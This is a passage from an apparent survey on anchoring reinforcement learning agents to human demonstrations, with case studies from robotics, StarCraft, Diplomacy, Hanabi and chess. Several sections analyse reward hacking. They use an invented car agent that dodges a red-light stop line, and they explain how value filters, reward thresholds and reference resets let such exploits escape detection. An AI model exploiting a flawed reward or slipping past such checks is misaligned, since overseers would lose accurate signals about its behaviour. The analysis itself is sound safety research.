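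Newer schedules can be cruder. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) sets the cloning weight to 10 for the first fifth of training and 0.01 afterwards. *ANCHOR* (2026), which studies agents that move from recorded data to live practice, reports that a fixed cloning weight of 10 was more stable on a pen-turning task than its own method but ended with lower success. Researchers still find the right pace by trial and error, and Rana and colleagues consider having to choose the annealing rate a weakness of the whole approach.

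### Loosening when the agent seems better

A schedule depends on the clock and takes no account of what the agent has learned. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, made the anchor depend on the agent's own value estimates. They trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality. Their cloning loss covers a recorded situation s and human action a only when

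Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)),

that is, when the critic (the network that estimates long-run value) rates the human action above the agent's. This test is called a Q-filter or value filter. It suits imperfect demonstrators, and theirs could be very imperfect. In a task where the robot had to slide a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded.

With the filter, the arm stacked three blocks 99% of the time when rewarded only for the finished tower. Cloning succeeded 1% of the time, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations never did. Removing the filter slowed learning on three blocks, but its effect on taller towers was mixed. Nair and colleagues also found that starting some practice runs partway through a demonstration inflated the critic's estimates, which the filter relies on.

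Others have had trouble with the filter even where the reward was sound. According to *SCAPE* (2021), switching the loss on and off can make the gradients oscillate. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) reports worse results with the filter in every comparison and suggests two causes, the abrupt switch and the critic's mistakes early in training. A variant in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a margin, so that cloning stops only when the agent's action looks clearly better:

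Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε · |Q(s, π(s))|.

The anchor can also switch off everywhere at once. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first trained one policy to get up from the ground and another to score goals, neither of them from human demonstrations. They then trained a single agent to maximize

(1 − λ) · Q − λ · KL(π‖teacher),

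using the get-up teacher when the robot was down and the scoring teacher when it was upright, with a separate λ for each. While the agent's predicted return is below a preset threshold, λ moves toward 1, which is pure imitation. Above the threshold it falls to 0, and the agent learns from reward alone.

The finished robot turned four times as fast as the manufacturer's scripted controller by pivoting on the corner of one foot, a movement the team says would be hard to script. Without the teachers, and with a reward only for goals scored or conceded, agents never learned to stand. They rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. In the full method, both the teachers and the reward discouraged rolling. A robot on the ground received a fixed penalty at every step and lost all positive reward, so agents still had a reason not to roll after the teachers had switched off.

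*UniBYD* (2025), a method for teaching robot hands from human demonstrations, ties the weight of its imitation reward to the agent's success rate. Once the agent has mastered a skill, the weight gradually falls to a minimum that has almost no effect.

### How a flawed reward removes the anchor

A value filter fails when the reward contains an exploit, as the red-light example shows. Suppose the demonstrator waited at the light. At first the critic has no data on dodging, and the cloning loss trains the agent to wait. Then, during random exploration, the car swings around the end of the stop line and earns 10. The critic learns from this reward and comes to rate the dodge at about 10 and waiting at 0. Once the agent starts choosing the dodge, the filter compares 0 with 10 and switches off the cloning loss at the red light, which leaves nothing to counter the exploit.

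The filter keeps the cloning loss only where the critic prefers the human action, and there the reward already pushes the agent toward that action. It removes the loss where the critic prefers a different action, which is the one situation where the designer needed the anchor. A margin of ε = 0.1 doesn't change this, because cloning would continue only if waiting were worth more than 9. Keeping the anchor here would require an ε greater than 1.

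A threshold on total reward has the same weakness. In the example, people average 0.109 and the agent at λ = 5 averages 0.189, so a rule that switches the anchor off once the agent outscores people would switch it off now. But suppose the designer regards a dodge as a loss of 10 instead of a gain. By that measure, people average 0.089 and the agent 0.046, so the agent has become worse than its demonstrators even though its training reward is 74% higher. Population-based training would have the same problem because it favors whichever λ scores highest. A success rate, as in *UniBYD*, is safer only if the exploit doesn't count as a success.

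Annealing on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on the reward, but it reaches the same point later. If λ falls linearly from 5 to 0 and the agent keeps up with the optimal policy, it dodges 5% of the time halfway through training, 12% at the 60% mark and 95% at the 80% mark. A designer who tested the agent at the halfway point could easily approve the rest of the schedule, because the agent would still rarely dodge.

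### Resetting the reference policy

Some designers periodically replace the reference policy with a copy of the current agent, which lets it keep improving under a constant λ. The exact solution shows where this leads. The first round of training multiplies each human probability by exp(r(a)/λ). The second round starts from that result and multiplies by the same factor again. After n rounds,

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( n · r(a)/λ ),

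which is the policy that a single round would have produced with an anchor strength of λ/n. Resetting is therefore annealing under another name, and it has no natural end.

With λ = 5, five rounds raise the agent's dodge rate from 0.7% to 95%. Each round's policy diverges from the previous one by at most 0.45, but the final policy diverges from human behavior by 6.4. A designer who monitored only the divergence from the latest reference would miss this larger change. PPO's limit on each update similarly slows the agent's departure from human behavior without preventing it.

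The reference can instead be updated with new human data. Zhao and colleagues refit their human model throughout training, but only on actions that the operator took, so the robot is never compared with a model of its own behavior.

### When loosening is safe

When the anchor is meant to suppress exploits, a designer should loosen it only after a check other than the training reward shows that the agent surpasses its demonstrators. This check must be one that the exploit can't also evade. In the red-light example, a violation counter that uses the simulator's own stop line would miss every dodge, but a person watching the recordings would notice them.

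Haarnoja and colleagues found flaws in their reward by testing their agent on physical robots. In simulation the agent often leaned forward as it walked, which made it faster, but real robots that did this tended to lose their balance and fall. Its powerful kicks and strides also broke gears in the robots' knees. Neither problem had lowered the simulated reward, so the team added a reward for staying upright and a penalty for high forces on the knee. Zhao and colleagues used a trained classifier to decide whether the robot had succeeded. Such a classifier can report false successes even if it did well in earlier tests, so a human operator corrected its mistakes with a foot pedal and the team retrained it on the corrections.

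The check has to compare the agent with its demonstrators in the same situations, and in enough of them. At λ = 5 the dodge is so rare that the designer would need to watch about 415 approaches to a red light for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An agent that passes at one strength may still fail at the next, because behavior can change abruptly at a break-even point. It is safer to lower λ in small steps, repeat the check after each and keep a copy of the last agent that passed. If the designer uses the same check to choose among many agents, some may pass by exploiting a gap in it, so it helps to hold back a few tests until the end.

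Loosening an anchor that only preserves skills or guides exploration requires less caution, and a schedule or a value filter may be enough. But a designer who suspects a loophole in the reward and has no independent check should keep the anchor at full strength and accept the demonstrators' performance as the limit.

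## StarCraft: human replays as a limit on self-play

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, first learned from human games and then trained against other agents, with a penalty throughout for departing from human play. The reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This left few loopholes because the designers wanted an agent that wins, so StarCraft mainly tests whether anchoring an agent to human play helps it explore and keep its skills. But the AlphaStar team also credits human data with keeping the agent from exploiting its interface.

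### Why random exploration fails

In StarCraft II, two players each command one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. A player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and scouts for the enemy, whose units stay hidden until the player's own units come near. A player who loses every building loses the game. A typical game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, and the agent receives the result only at the end.

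An agent that acts at random will hardly ever assemble an army and destroy a base, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Even a competent agent has trouble discovering a new strategy. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will handle them badly and lose more often. To learn that aircraft are useful, it would have to perform, by chance, a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

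Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) give a more specific example in their paper on *TStarBot-X*, a reimplementation of AlphaStar at Tencent. A Zerg player who expects an attack by flying Mutalisks should build Hydralisks, which are strong against them. Hydralisks need a special den, which needs an upgraded main building. People learn this by reading the unit descriptions and playing a few games. An agent may order the upgrade only once in thousands of steps, and then has to work out from the game's final result whether it helped.

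In early experiments, Calderone, Keet and colleagues (2017) tried standard reinforcement learning agents in *StarCraft II*. The agents reached roughly a novice's level on small training exercises but made no significant progress on the full game.

### Four uses of human replays

Vinyals and colleagues began by training a separate network for each race to imitate 971,000 replays from players in the top 22%. Each network predicts the player's next action from the game so far and from z, a summary of the player's strategy. This summary lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, along with everything else that appeared during the game. The team left z blank 10% of the time so that the network could also play without it.

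They then fine-tuned the clones on 16,000 winning replays by players rated above 6,200, a very high rating on the game's official ladder. In games between two Protoss players, this raised the clone's win rate against the built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96%. On the ladder, the clones ranked above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning.

The third use was the KL penalty for departing from the clone. The fourth was a set of extra rewards for following a z drawn at random from a human game. One reward was for matching the build order, and others were for matching the units, buildings and upgrades. Each reward was active only a quarter of the time. In the final ladder games, the agent received no z and chose its own strategy.

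### What each use added

The team added these elements one at a time to measure how much human data helped. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings. A larger gap between two players means a more one-sided match. A bot that never acts is rated zero, and two of the game's built-in bots are included for comparison.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Agent trained without human data | 149 |
| Built-in Very Easy bot | 418 |
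| Built-in Elite bot | 603 |
| Clone, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was rated below the Very Easy bot. Starting from the clone made its rating much higher, but reinforcement learning without the penalty then added only 84 points. Introducing the penalty added another 380. Under the normal-curve version of the team's rating formula, a player with an 84-point lead wins about 58% of games, and one with a 380-point lead wins about 83%.

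The penalty therefore made the agent better at earning its stated reward. One would expect this if the penalty preserved skills or guided exploration, whereas blocking a winning exploit would have made the agent earn less. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) gives both preserved skills and guided exploration as explanations. Self-play tends to concentrate on strategies that are easy to improve and abandon those that need more practice, and the penalty keeps the agent trying the harder ones. The ablation can't show how much of the gain came from remembering old strategies and how much from finding better versions of them.

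These experiments were much smaller than the main project. They covered one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and left out the exploiter agents described below. Training stopped after 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what one agent would process in AlphaStar's full 44 days at the reported speed. An agent without human data might have improved with more time. The team added z last, so the 140-point gain is what z contributes on top of the penalty, and z might contribute more without the penalty.

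The choice of test opponents somewhat favored agents trained on human data. The opponents came from AlphaStar's own league, whose members all started as clones, and from agents trained to follow selected strategies such as an early attack with cannons. An agent that had never encountered human strategies would be poorly prepared for these opponents. The test is reasonable for an agent that will play people, but it doesn't measure how well an agent could play StarCraft in general. The ratings also don't show how human the agents' play was.

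### Did the human prior prevent exploits?

AlphaStar's interface lets it do some things that people cannot. It can select any group of its units wherever they are, and it can target places outside its camera view more precisely than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues say that in practice it does not seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior". If they are right, anchoring to human play prevented a real exploit, since winning through superhuman control would earn the reward even though the contest was unfair.

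Their evidence is a statement by Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player on the team and an author of the paper. Wünsch says AlphaStar's control is excellent but doesn't feel superhuman, and that with a limited camera it sometimes misses things when he attacks in several places. He mentions neither of the two abilities, nor the human prior. He says the agent feels very different from an earlier version because of the limits the team placed on it.

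Those limits are another plausible explanation. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, had to move a camera to see the map in detail, and reacted after a delay of about 110 milliseconds. The team reports no experiment that isolates the anchor's effect by training agents with and without it under the same limits and counting how often each used the extra abilities. They found that loosening the limit on actions lowered the agent's rating, possibly because the agent then spent more effort on controlling individual units than on learning varied strategies. An agent may therefore leave an advantage unused because it never learned to use it well.

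Two later agents offer a little more evidence, because their designers set no explicit cap on actions per minute. Han and colleagues' agent averaged 202 and peaked at 553, which they say is slower than many expert players. StarCraft Commander, the agent in *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020), was limited only by its delays but acted more slowly than they allowed, "probably because it learns from human replays". Its average rose during reinforcement learning from 250 actions a minute to around 400, which is still comparable to top players. The anchor may have slowed this rise but did not stop it, and neither team trained an agent without the anchor for comparison.

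An anchor also can't remove an advantage that is built into the clone's controls. A person selects units first and then gives them an order, while AlphaStar and TStarBot-X can do both in a single action. Han and colleagues found that with combined actions, about 80–85% of their agent's actions were effective, compared with about 50% for a clone that had to select and order separately. By their figures, AlphaStar's Zerg agent averaged 211 effective actions out of 259, or 81%. When designers convert human replays into combined actions, the clone learns to use them, so a penalty for departing from the clone doesn't discourage them.

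### Exploiter agents and remaining weaknesses

The AlphaStar team relied on other agents to find weaknesses in its play. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that trains only against its latest copy may forget how to beat older ones. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league of almost 900 saved players, produced by 12 agents. The three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They met past players with probability proportional to

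(1 − x)^p,

where x is the main agent's chance of winning and p controls how strongly it favors difficult opponents. With p = 2, for example, it would meet an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

The other nine agents were exploiters, which here means they looked for flaws in an opponent's play rather than in the reward. Main exploiters targeted the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. In the small-scale experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

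After a main exploiter joined the league, the team reset it to the agent cloned from human play, so its next search for weaknesses began with human strategies. In StarCraft Commander, exploiters rewarded only for winning had great difficulty learning the reaper rush, an early attack that people often use. Rewarding exploiters for following specified human strategies produced stronger attackers, and the main agent learned to defend against the rush even when human opponents used it.

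AlphaStar's final version ranked above 99.8% of human players on the ladder. Its opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, and each race's final agent played only 30 games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation does not directly measure how well people could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly. In the replays, Han and colleagues found a game in which AlphaStar ignored an enemy worker hiding near its base and then lost to a rush of workers and defensive buildings. Irpan's *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, written before he had read the paper, describes a rough consensus that the agent had clear gaps in its knowledge but made up for them with very good execution.

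Anchoring AlphaStar to human replays allowed unfamiliar play but did not preserve the full variety of human play. In DeepMind's blog post, the professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer calls its play "unimaginably unusual" and attributes this to training in the league. But when Han and colleagues counted units in its games against people, they found that it fought with the same few types in every Zerg-against-Zerg game.

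### What reimplementations found

Han and colleagues had 309,571 Zerg-against-Zerg replays, but their first clone, trained by ordinary cloning, beat the Elite bot only 68% of the time. Much of a replay consists of waiting or of a general-purpose command whose effect depends on its target, while some important actions are rare. The team gave waiting a weight of 0.2 and the general command 0.25, and increased the weight of rare actions up to tenfold. The win rate rose to 85%, and fine-tuning on 1,500 games by stronger players brought it to 90%.

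The reweighting made the clone a better player but a less accurate model of people. Weighting each action's loss by w pushes the clone toward probabilities proportional to w times the human probability. Its odds of taking a rare action instead of waiting can therefore be up to 50 times (10/0.2) the human odds. An agent anchored to this clone can use rare actions far more often than people do without penalty. This suits an anchor meant to encourage exploration but would weaken one meant to suppress rare exploits.

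Wang and colleagues had fewer replays, but the number mattered less than they expected. With the same training settings, clones fitted to 4,638 and 105,034 replays both beat the Elite bot just over 70% of the time at their best, although the first soon began to overfit. A clone fitted to 17,173 replays by stronger players reached about 85%. Training on the full set in larger batches, then fine-tuning on a small set of wins by strong players, raised the rate above 97%. In four statistics, including the numbers of workers and barracks, the finished clone's games had a similar spread to human games. This comparison tests the reference policy, but not whether the agent stayed close to it afterwards.

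TStarBot-X measured this directly. It penalized departures from the clone only in the first four minutes of each game and, a quarter of the time, rewarded the agent for following a human build order. The agent's openings still moved steadily away from the human ones. In a two-day test with the rewards for following z always on, the distance stopped growing much, but the agent improved far more slowly, at least in the short term.

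AlphaStar's league was also hard to reproduce with less computing power. Han and colleagues used 288 graphics processors, but AlphaStar's league processed data about 50 times as fast. In a five-day test with AlphaStar's types of agent, nearly the whole league converged on the same five unit types. Exploiters that restarted from the clone could not catch up with the main agent in the time available, and Zerg-against-Zerg games may offer less variety to begin with.

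The team restored some variety by fine-tuning six clones on replays that featured particular units or strategies, then starting new exploiters from them. Each exploiter had a stronger penalty for departing from its own clone. The team also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as upgrading the main building when Mutalisks seem likely, and penalized the main agent for ignoring them. After 8, 25 and 33 days of training, the main agent played three people ranked diamond or master, levels below AlphaStar's, and lost only one game, to the last of them. But it had picked up habits from playing against its training partners. At one stage it built anti-aircraft defenses whenever opponents walled off their own base, even if it had seen no aircraft, because a strong exploiter in the league used a wall to prepare an air attack.

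StarCraft Commander's most unusual strategy was more useful. In a live match in 2020, where it beat two professional champions 2–0 each, it massed Vikings, aircraft that can land, and used them to fight on the ground. People seldom play this way, but Wang and colleagues report that some players adopted the strategy afterwards. It is a good candidate for a legitimate improvement, and the agent found it despite a KL penalty for deviating from human play. Since the team never trained the agent without that penalty, we cannot tell whether the penalty delayed the discovery or helped by giving the agent the skills it needed.

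### Games mastered without human data

Superhuman play does not always require human games, since AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, reached it in Go entirely through self-play. Go is easier to learn from scratch because even random moves lead to a finished game with a winner. A Go program can also compute the exact position that follows any move, so it can search ahead and train on the better moves it finds. Vinyals and colleagues avoided search in StarCraft because the available models of the game were imperfect.

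OpenAI Five reached professional level in Dota 2 without human demonstrations. Dota 2 is a team battle game that resembles StarCraft in its length and hidden information. Instead of demonstrations, the developers used frequent, hand-designed rewards. They also simplified some rules, limited the choice of characters and wrote fixed programs for parts of the game. Human knowledge still entered the training through the rewards and the rules.

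Stratego, a board game in which players can't identify enemy pieces by looking at them, shows that hidden information alone doesn't make human data necessary. DeepNash, the agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned only from self-play and ranked third on a large online platform after 50 matches. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025) reports far stronger play from an agent that cost a few thousand dollars to train.

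The closest recent comparison with StarCraft is Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game in which each player tries to find and capture the opponent's base on a partly hidden map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent without human games or a league, using a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After a week of training on four GPUs, the agent topped the public ladder for ten weeks and beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

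Even so, starting training on full-size maps did not work, because a random agent rarely reached the enemy base. Straka and colleagues began with the bases two to six squares apart and increased the distance in stages as the agent improved. This gave the agent wins to learn from, as human replays did for AlphaStar. The game also has far fewer possible actions, at most 4,761 at a time on the largest map (23 × 23 squares with nine options each), compared with about 10^26 in StarCraft.

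DeepMind argues in its blog post that an agent would have almost no chance of developing successful StarCraft strategies "without some prior knowledge". The ablation supports this for AlphaStar's methods and a short training run, but the knowledge need not come from replays. A carefully staged curriculum or hand-designed rewards might also work in StarCraft, although success in smaller games doesn't prove it. StarCraft and these smaller games are all competitive, so an agent can succeed in them with a style no person would recognize. That same unfamiliarity may cause an agent to fail when it has to cooperate with people.

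## Diplomacy, Hanabi and chess: staying compatible with human players

Diplomacy and Hanabi require an agent to cooperate with people, unlike the one-on-one StarCraft games that AlphaStar played.

### Why self-play fails with partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Every such game has a value v. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the second has one that holds any opponent to at most v on average. Self-play can in principle find both. If one training run produces the first strategy and an unrelated run produces the second, the first player earns exactly v on average when the two meet. Neither strategy depends on the opponent's habits, and an opponent who plays strangely can't do any better.

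This guarantee no longer holds when players need to cooperate, as in Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry another unit across water or support another unit, even another player's. Players need allies to make progress, even though only one can win. In the no-press version they can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their orders.

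Suppose two players want to take a province from a third. Either can attack while the other supports, and both plans work. But a support order has no effect unless it matches the attack exactly, so if both players support and neither attacks, they don't take the province. A game with ten such independent choices has 1,024 combinations that work equally well, and the reward doesn't favor the one people use. More training doesn't help, because an agent that already coordinates perfectly with its copies has no errors to correct.

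### An agent with its own conventions

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. DORA had an average score of 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. An agent trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of the time, so DORA was still far from the ideal strategy.

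In the seven-player game, each player's score is the square of their supply center count, divided by the sum of all seven players' squared counts. Seven equally good players therefore average 14.3% each. The table shows how one agent scored when playing with six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that looks one turn ahead using models of human play.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
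|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent trained from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent trained from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Being weaker than SearchBot doesn't seem to explain DORA's 11.0%, because SearchBot should then have done better among six DORAs. The two DORA runs give the clearest evidence for separate conventions. They differ only in their random starting point and should be about equally strong, yet each does badly among copies of the other.

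The agent in the last two rows started from human games and, during training, took its candidate moves from a frozen model trained to imitate humans. It did very well with SearchBot and very badly with DORA. How well an agent plays seven-player Diplomacy therefore depends on the other players.

Training scores would not have revealed the problem. The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so an agent playing against copies of itself averages 14.3% no matter how well it would do with people.

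### How piKL works

Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, a search method that keeps every player in the calculation close to a model of human play. In Diplomacy, it works as follows on each turn:

1. A cloned policy τ proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders.
2. A network trained on human games estimates how good the position after any combination of actions would be for each player.
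3. The program simulates many rounds in which all players choose at once. Player i tries to maximize u_i(π_i, π_others) − λ · KL(π_i‖τ_i), where u_i is the expected reward given everyone's policies.
4. After each round, the program works out Q(a), the average reward that action a would have earned against the others' choices so far. It then sets the player's next policy to π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + λ · log τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ), where κ shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on.
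5. The agent averages its policies over all rounds and samples its actual orders from the result.

Once κ is negligible, the formula in step 4 becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the same solution as for a single decision, except that Q now depends on the other players, who are adjusting their own policies at the same time. The method reduces to hedge, a standard algorithm for finding equilibria, when λ = 0, and every player copies the clone when λ is very large.

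Jacob and colleagues prove that the final policy's divergence from τ approaches at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. This holds because a player can always copy τ without penalty, so it won't accept a penalty greater than the most it could gain. But the bound is loose. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it permits a divergence of 10, enough to allow actions that are extremely rare under τ. Only measurement can therefore show whether an agent stays close to human play.

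For chess and Go, the team did not need a new algorithm. Programs for these games commonly use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by repeatedly following the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1).

Here N is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is how often the search has tried move a, and c is a setting. Earlier researchers had shown that this approximates a forward KL penalty with λ of about c/√N. If τ comes from human games, c sets how strongly the search is anchored to human play. The Diplomacy method uses reverse KL, but the team reports that the exact form made little difference for its purposes, which is plausible when the reward has no large exploit.

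### Better predictions and stronger play

In chess and Go, a range of settings showed none of the expected tradeoff between playing well and playing like a person. The table shows how often the search's first choice matched the human move and how often the search beat the clone it started from. The chess clone learned from online players rated 1900–1999, and the Go clone learned from professionals.

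| Setting c | Chess moves predicted | Chess win rate | Go moves predicted | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Down to c = 1, the search played better than the clone and predicted human moves more accurately. Its accuracy fell below the clone's only at c = 0.5. The gains in accuracy are small but well outside the margin of error. For comparison, KataGo, a leading Go program that learns mostly by self-play, matched at most 43% of professional moves. The team did not test its chess and Go agents against people.

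Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other hints and try to play the cards of each color in order, for a maximum score of 25. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Players develop conventions about what a hint implies, so a partner who reads hints differently can ruin a game. The λ values are larger in Hanabi because the rewards are larger.

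| Anchor strength | Human moves predicted | Score with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| λ = 10 | About the same | 15.2 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| λ = 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 |

Some of this improvement arises because the clone samples its moves, so it sometimes picks a bad one to which it assigns a low probability. When it always took its most probable move instead, it scored 19.7 without search. Adding the search at λ = 10 raised the score to 22.0, a much smaller gain than the one in the table.

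The unanchored search did worse than the search at λ = 0.5 even when paired with a copy of itself. Each player's search assumes the partner follows the behavioral clone. This assumption is roughly true with a moderate anchor but badly wrong when both players search without one.

In Diplomacy, piKL search at λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 21.1% against six copies of the clone. At λ = 0.001 it scored 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for unanchored hedge, and it also predicted human orders better than unanchored search did. Its advantage was smaller in a mixed pool of agents, where piKL averaged 32.9% and the best unanchored search averaged 31.3%.

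### Why a moderate anchor can improve both

A clone makes tactical errors that the people it learned from would not, because it predicts a move from the position alone. Strong players also check what happens next, and the search does some of that checking for the clone.

In an invented example, a model trained to imitate chess players assigns 50% probability to a natural-looking capture, 40% to a quiet move and 10% to an odd retreat. The capture loses a piece two moves later, which a player of this strength would usually notice. The moves have values Q of −0.3, 0 and 0.1, respectively. Multiplying each probability by exp(Q/λ) with λ = 0.3 and rescaling gives 25% for the capture, 55% for the quiet move and 19% for the retreat. The agent now plays better, and its first choice is the move that people are most likely to make.

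At λ = 0.05, the probability of the retreat rises to 65%, making it the first choice. The agent now overrides a strong human preference for a small gain in value. A moderate anchor corrects large errors, which people also tend to avoid, and follows human habit when options are nearly equal in value.

Several results from Jacob and colleagues fit this explanation. Search improved predictions more for stronger chess players than for weaker ones, and more in slow games, where people have time to calculate. For players rated 1900–1999, the gain was 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 in the slowest games. For players rated about 1100, even c = 2 made predictions worse, presumably because those players make many of the mistakes that the search removes. In Hanabi, the anchored agents avoided many of the clone's blunders, especially those that lose the game, but kept its signaling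 conventions.

The explanation also implies that the benefit is limited, because it depends on the clone playing worse than its demonstrators. Once the search has corrected the clone's own mistakes, any further improvement has to come from moves that people would not make.

### Diplodocus and its tournament

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally calculating. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) replaces it with a range of values in a method called DiL-piKL. In each simulated round, the method draws a λ at random for each player, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The higher the λ, the more the player sticks to familiar moves instead of calculating freely.

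The agent includes itself in this mixture during the simulation, because the other players don't know what type it is. It then chooses its real move with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, always taking an action that humans would take one time in a thousand adds a penalty of only 0.0007, on a scale where winning outright is worth 1. At λ = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.69. The penalty on the agent's own moves is therefore almost irrelevant after the first turn, for which the team used λ = 0.01 to make openings more varied and human. The agent, named Diplodocus, is compatible with human players mainly because it predicts that they will play like humans.

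The team also used DiL-piKL to choose moves during training, keeping most of DORA's self-play procedure and leaving τ frozen throughout. The value network therefore learns what a position is worth when competent, human-like players continue from it. A network trained on the clone's games would undervalue positions that need accurate play, because the clone would soon blunder.

An agent initialized from the clone and then trained without a penalty drifted away from human play. In a population of earlier agents, it scored 15% on average, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%.

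The team then ran 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The participants knew an agent was present but not which player it was. The Low and High versions of Diplodocus differ in the smaller of the two λ values used in training, 0.0001 for Low and 0.01 for High. BRBot learned to score as high as possible against models trained to imitate human players.

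| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Elo rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. As Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, they are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or, on this evidence alone, better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than chance would easily explain. A contractor also ended some of the first 80 or so games too early, which the team corrected when it noticed.

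Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed sharply about which one. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another called it "very weak".

Experts' comments on DORA suggest that it played by conventions foreign to humans. One thought it misjudged what people were likely to do and ignored their desire for revenge. Another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it.

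### Hanabi with human partners, and Cicero

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested an anchored Hanabi agent in two large experiments with human players. The method, piKL3, uses a human reference policy in imitation learning, search and reinforcement learning. It outperformed the common alternative of training an agent to best respond to a plain clone of human play. The study also found that human experts scored surprisingly low with unfamiliar partners of varied skill, so a poor score with strangers doesn't by itself prove that an agent's conventions are unlike human ones. The main limitation of piKL3 is that it needs a lot of human data to learn the reference policy.

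Cicero, Meta's 2022 agent, extended piKL to the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. Its model of human play predicted each player's orders from the conversation as well as the board. A piKL search then adjusted those predictions toward orders that served each player's interests, and Cicero chose its own orders in response. A language model wrote messages to fit the resulting plan. The search mattered because a pure clone is easy to manipulate in conversation. For example, it may well leave Paris if another player thanks it for agreeing to do so. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

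### What the anchor suppressed

In these games, the anchor mostly suppressed conventions unfamiliar to human players. The rewards, for winning at Diplomacy and scoring points in Hanabi, match what the designers want, and the rules leave little room to earn them dishonestly. DORA's play was legitimate under its reward.

BRBot comes closest to a reward exploit, because its simulator was flawed. The clones it trained against blunder more than people do, so it could earn reward from mistakes that people seldom make. One expert remarked that BRBot succeeded mostly when its neighbors made severe mistakes. Diplodocus trained against simulated opponents that avoid the worst blunders, which fixes the simulator rather than restraining the agent. Diplodocus scored higher than BRBot in the tournament, but the difference is within the margin of error, so the result can't confirm that the fix raised its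 score.

The anchor also did not remove all unfamiliar play. One expert said that Diplodocus-Low made some moves no one would expect from a person, but which were stronger than a person's. An agent whose own λ is almost zero can make such moves whenever it predicts that other players will respond well.

### Human-like movement

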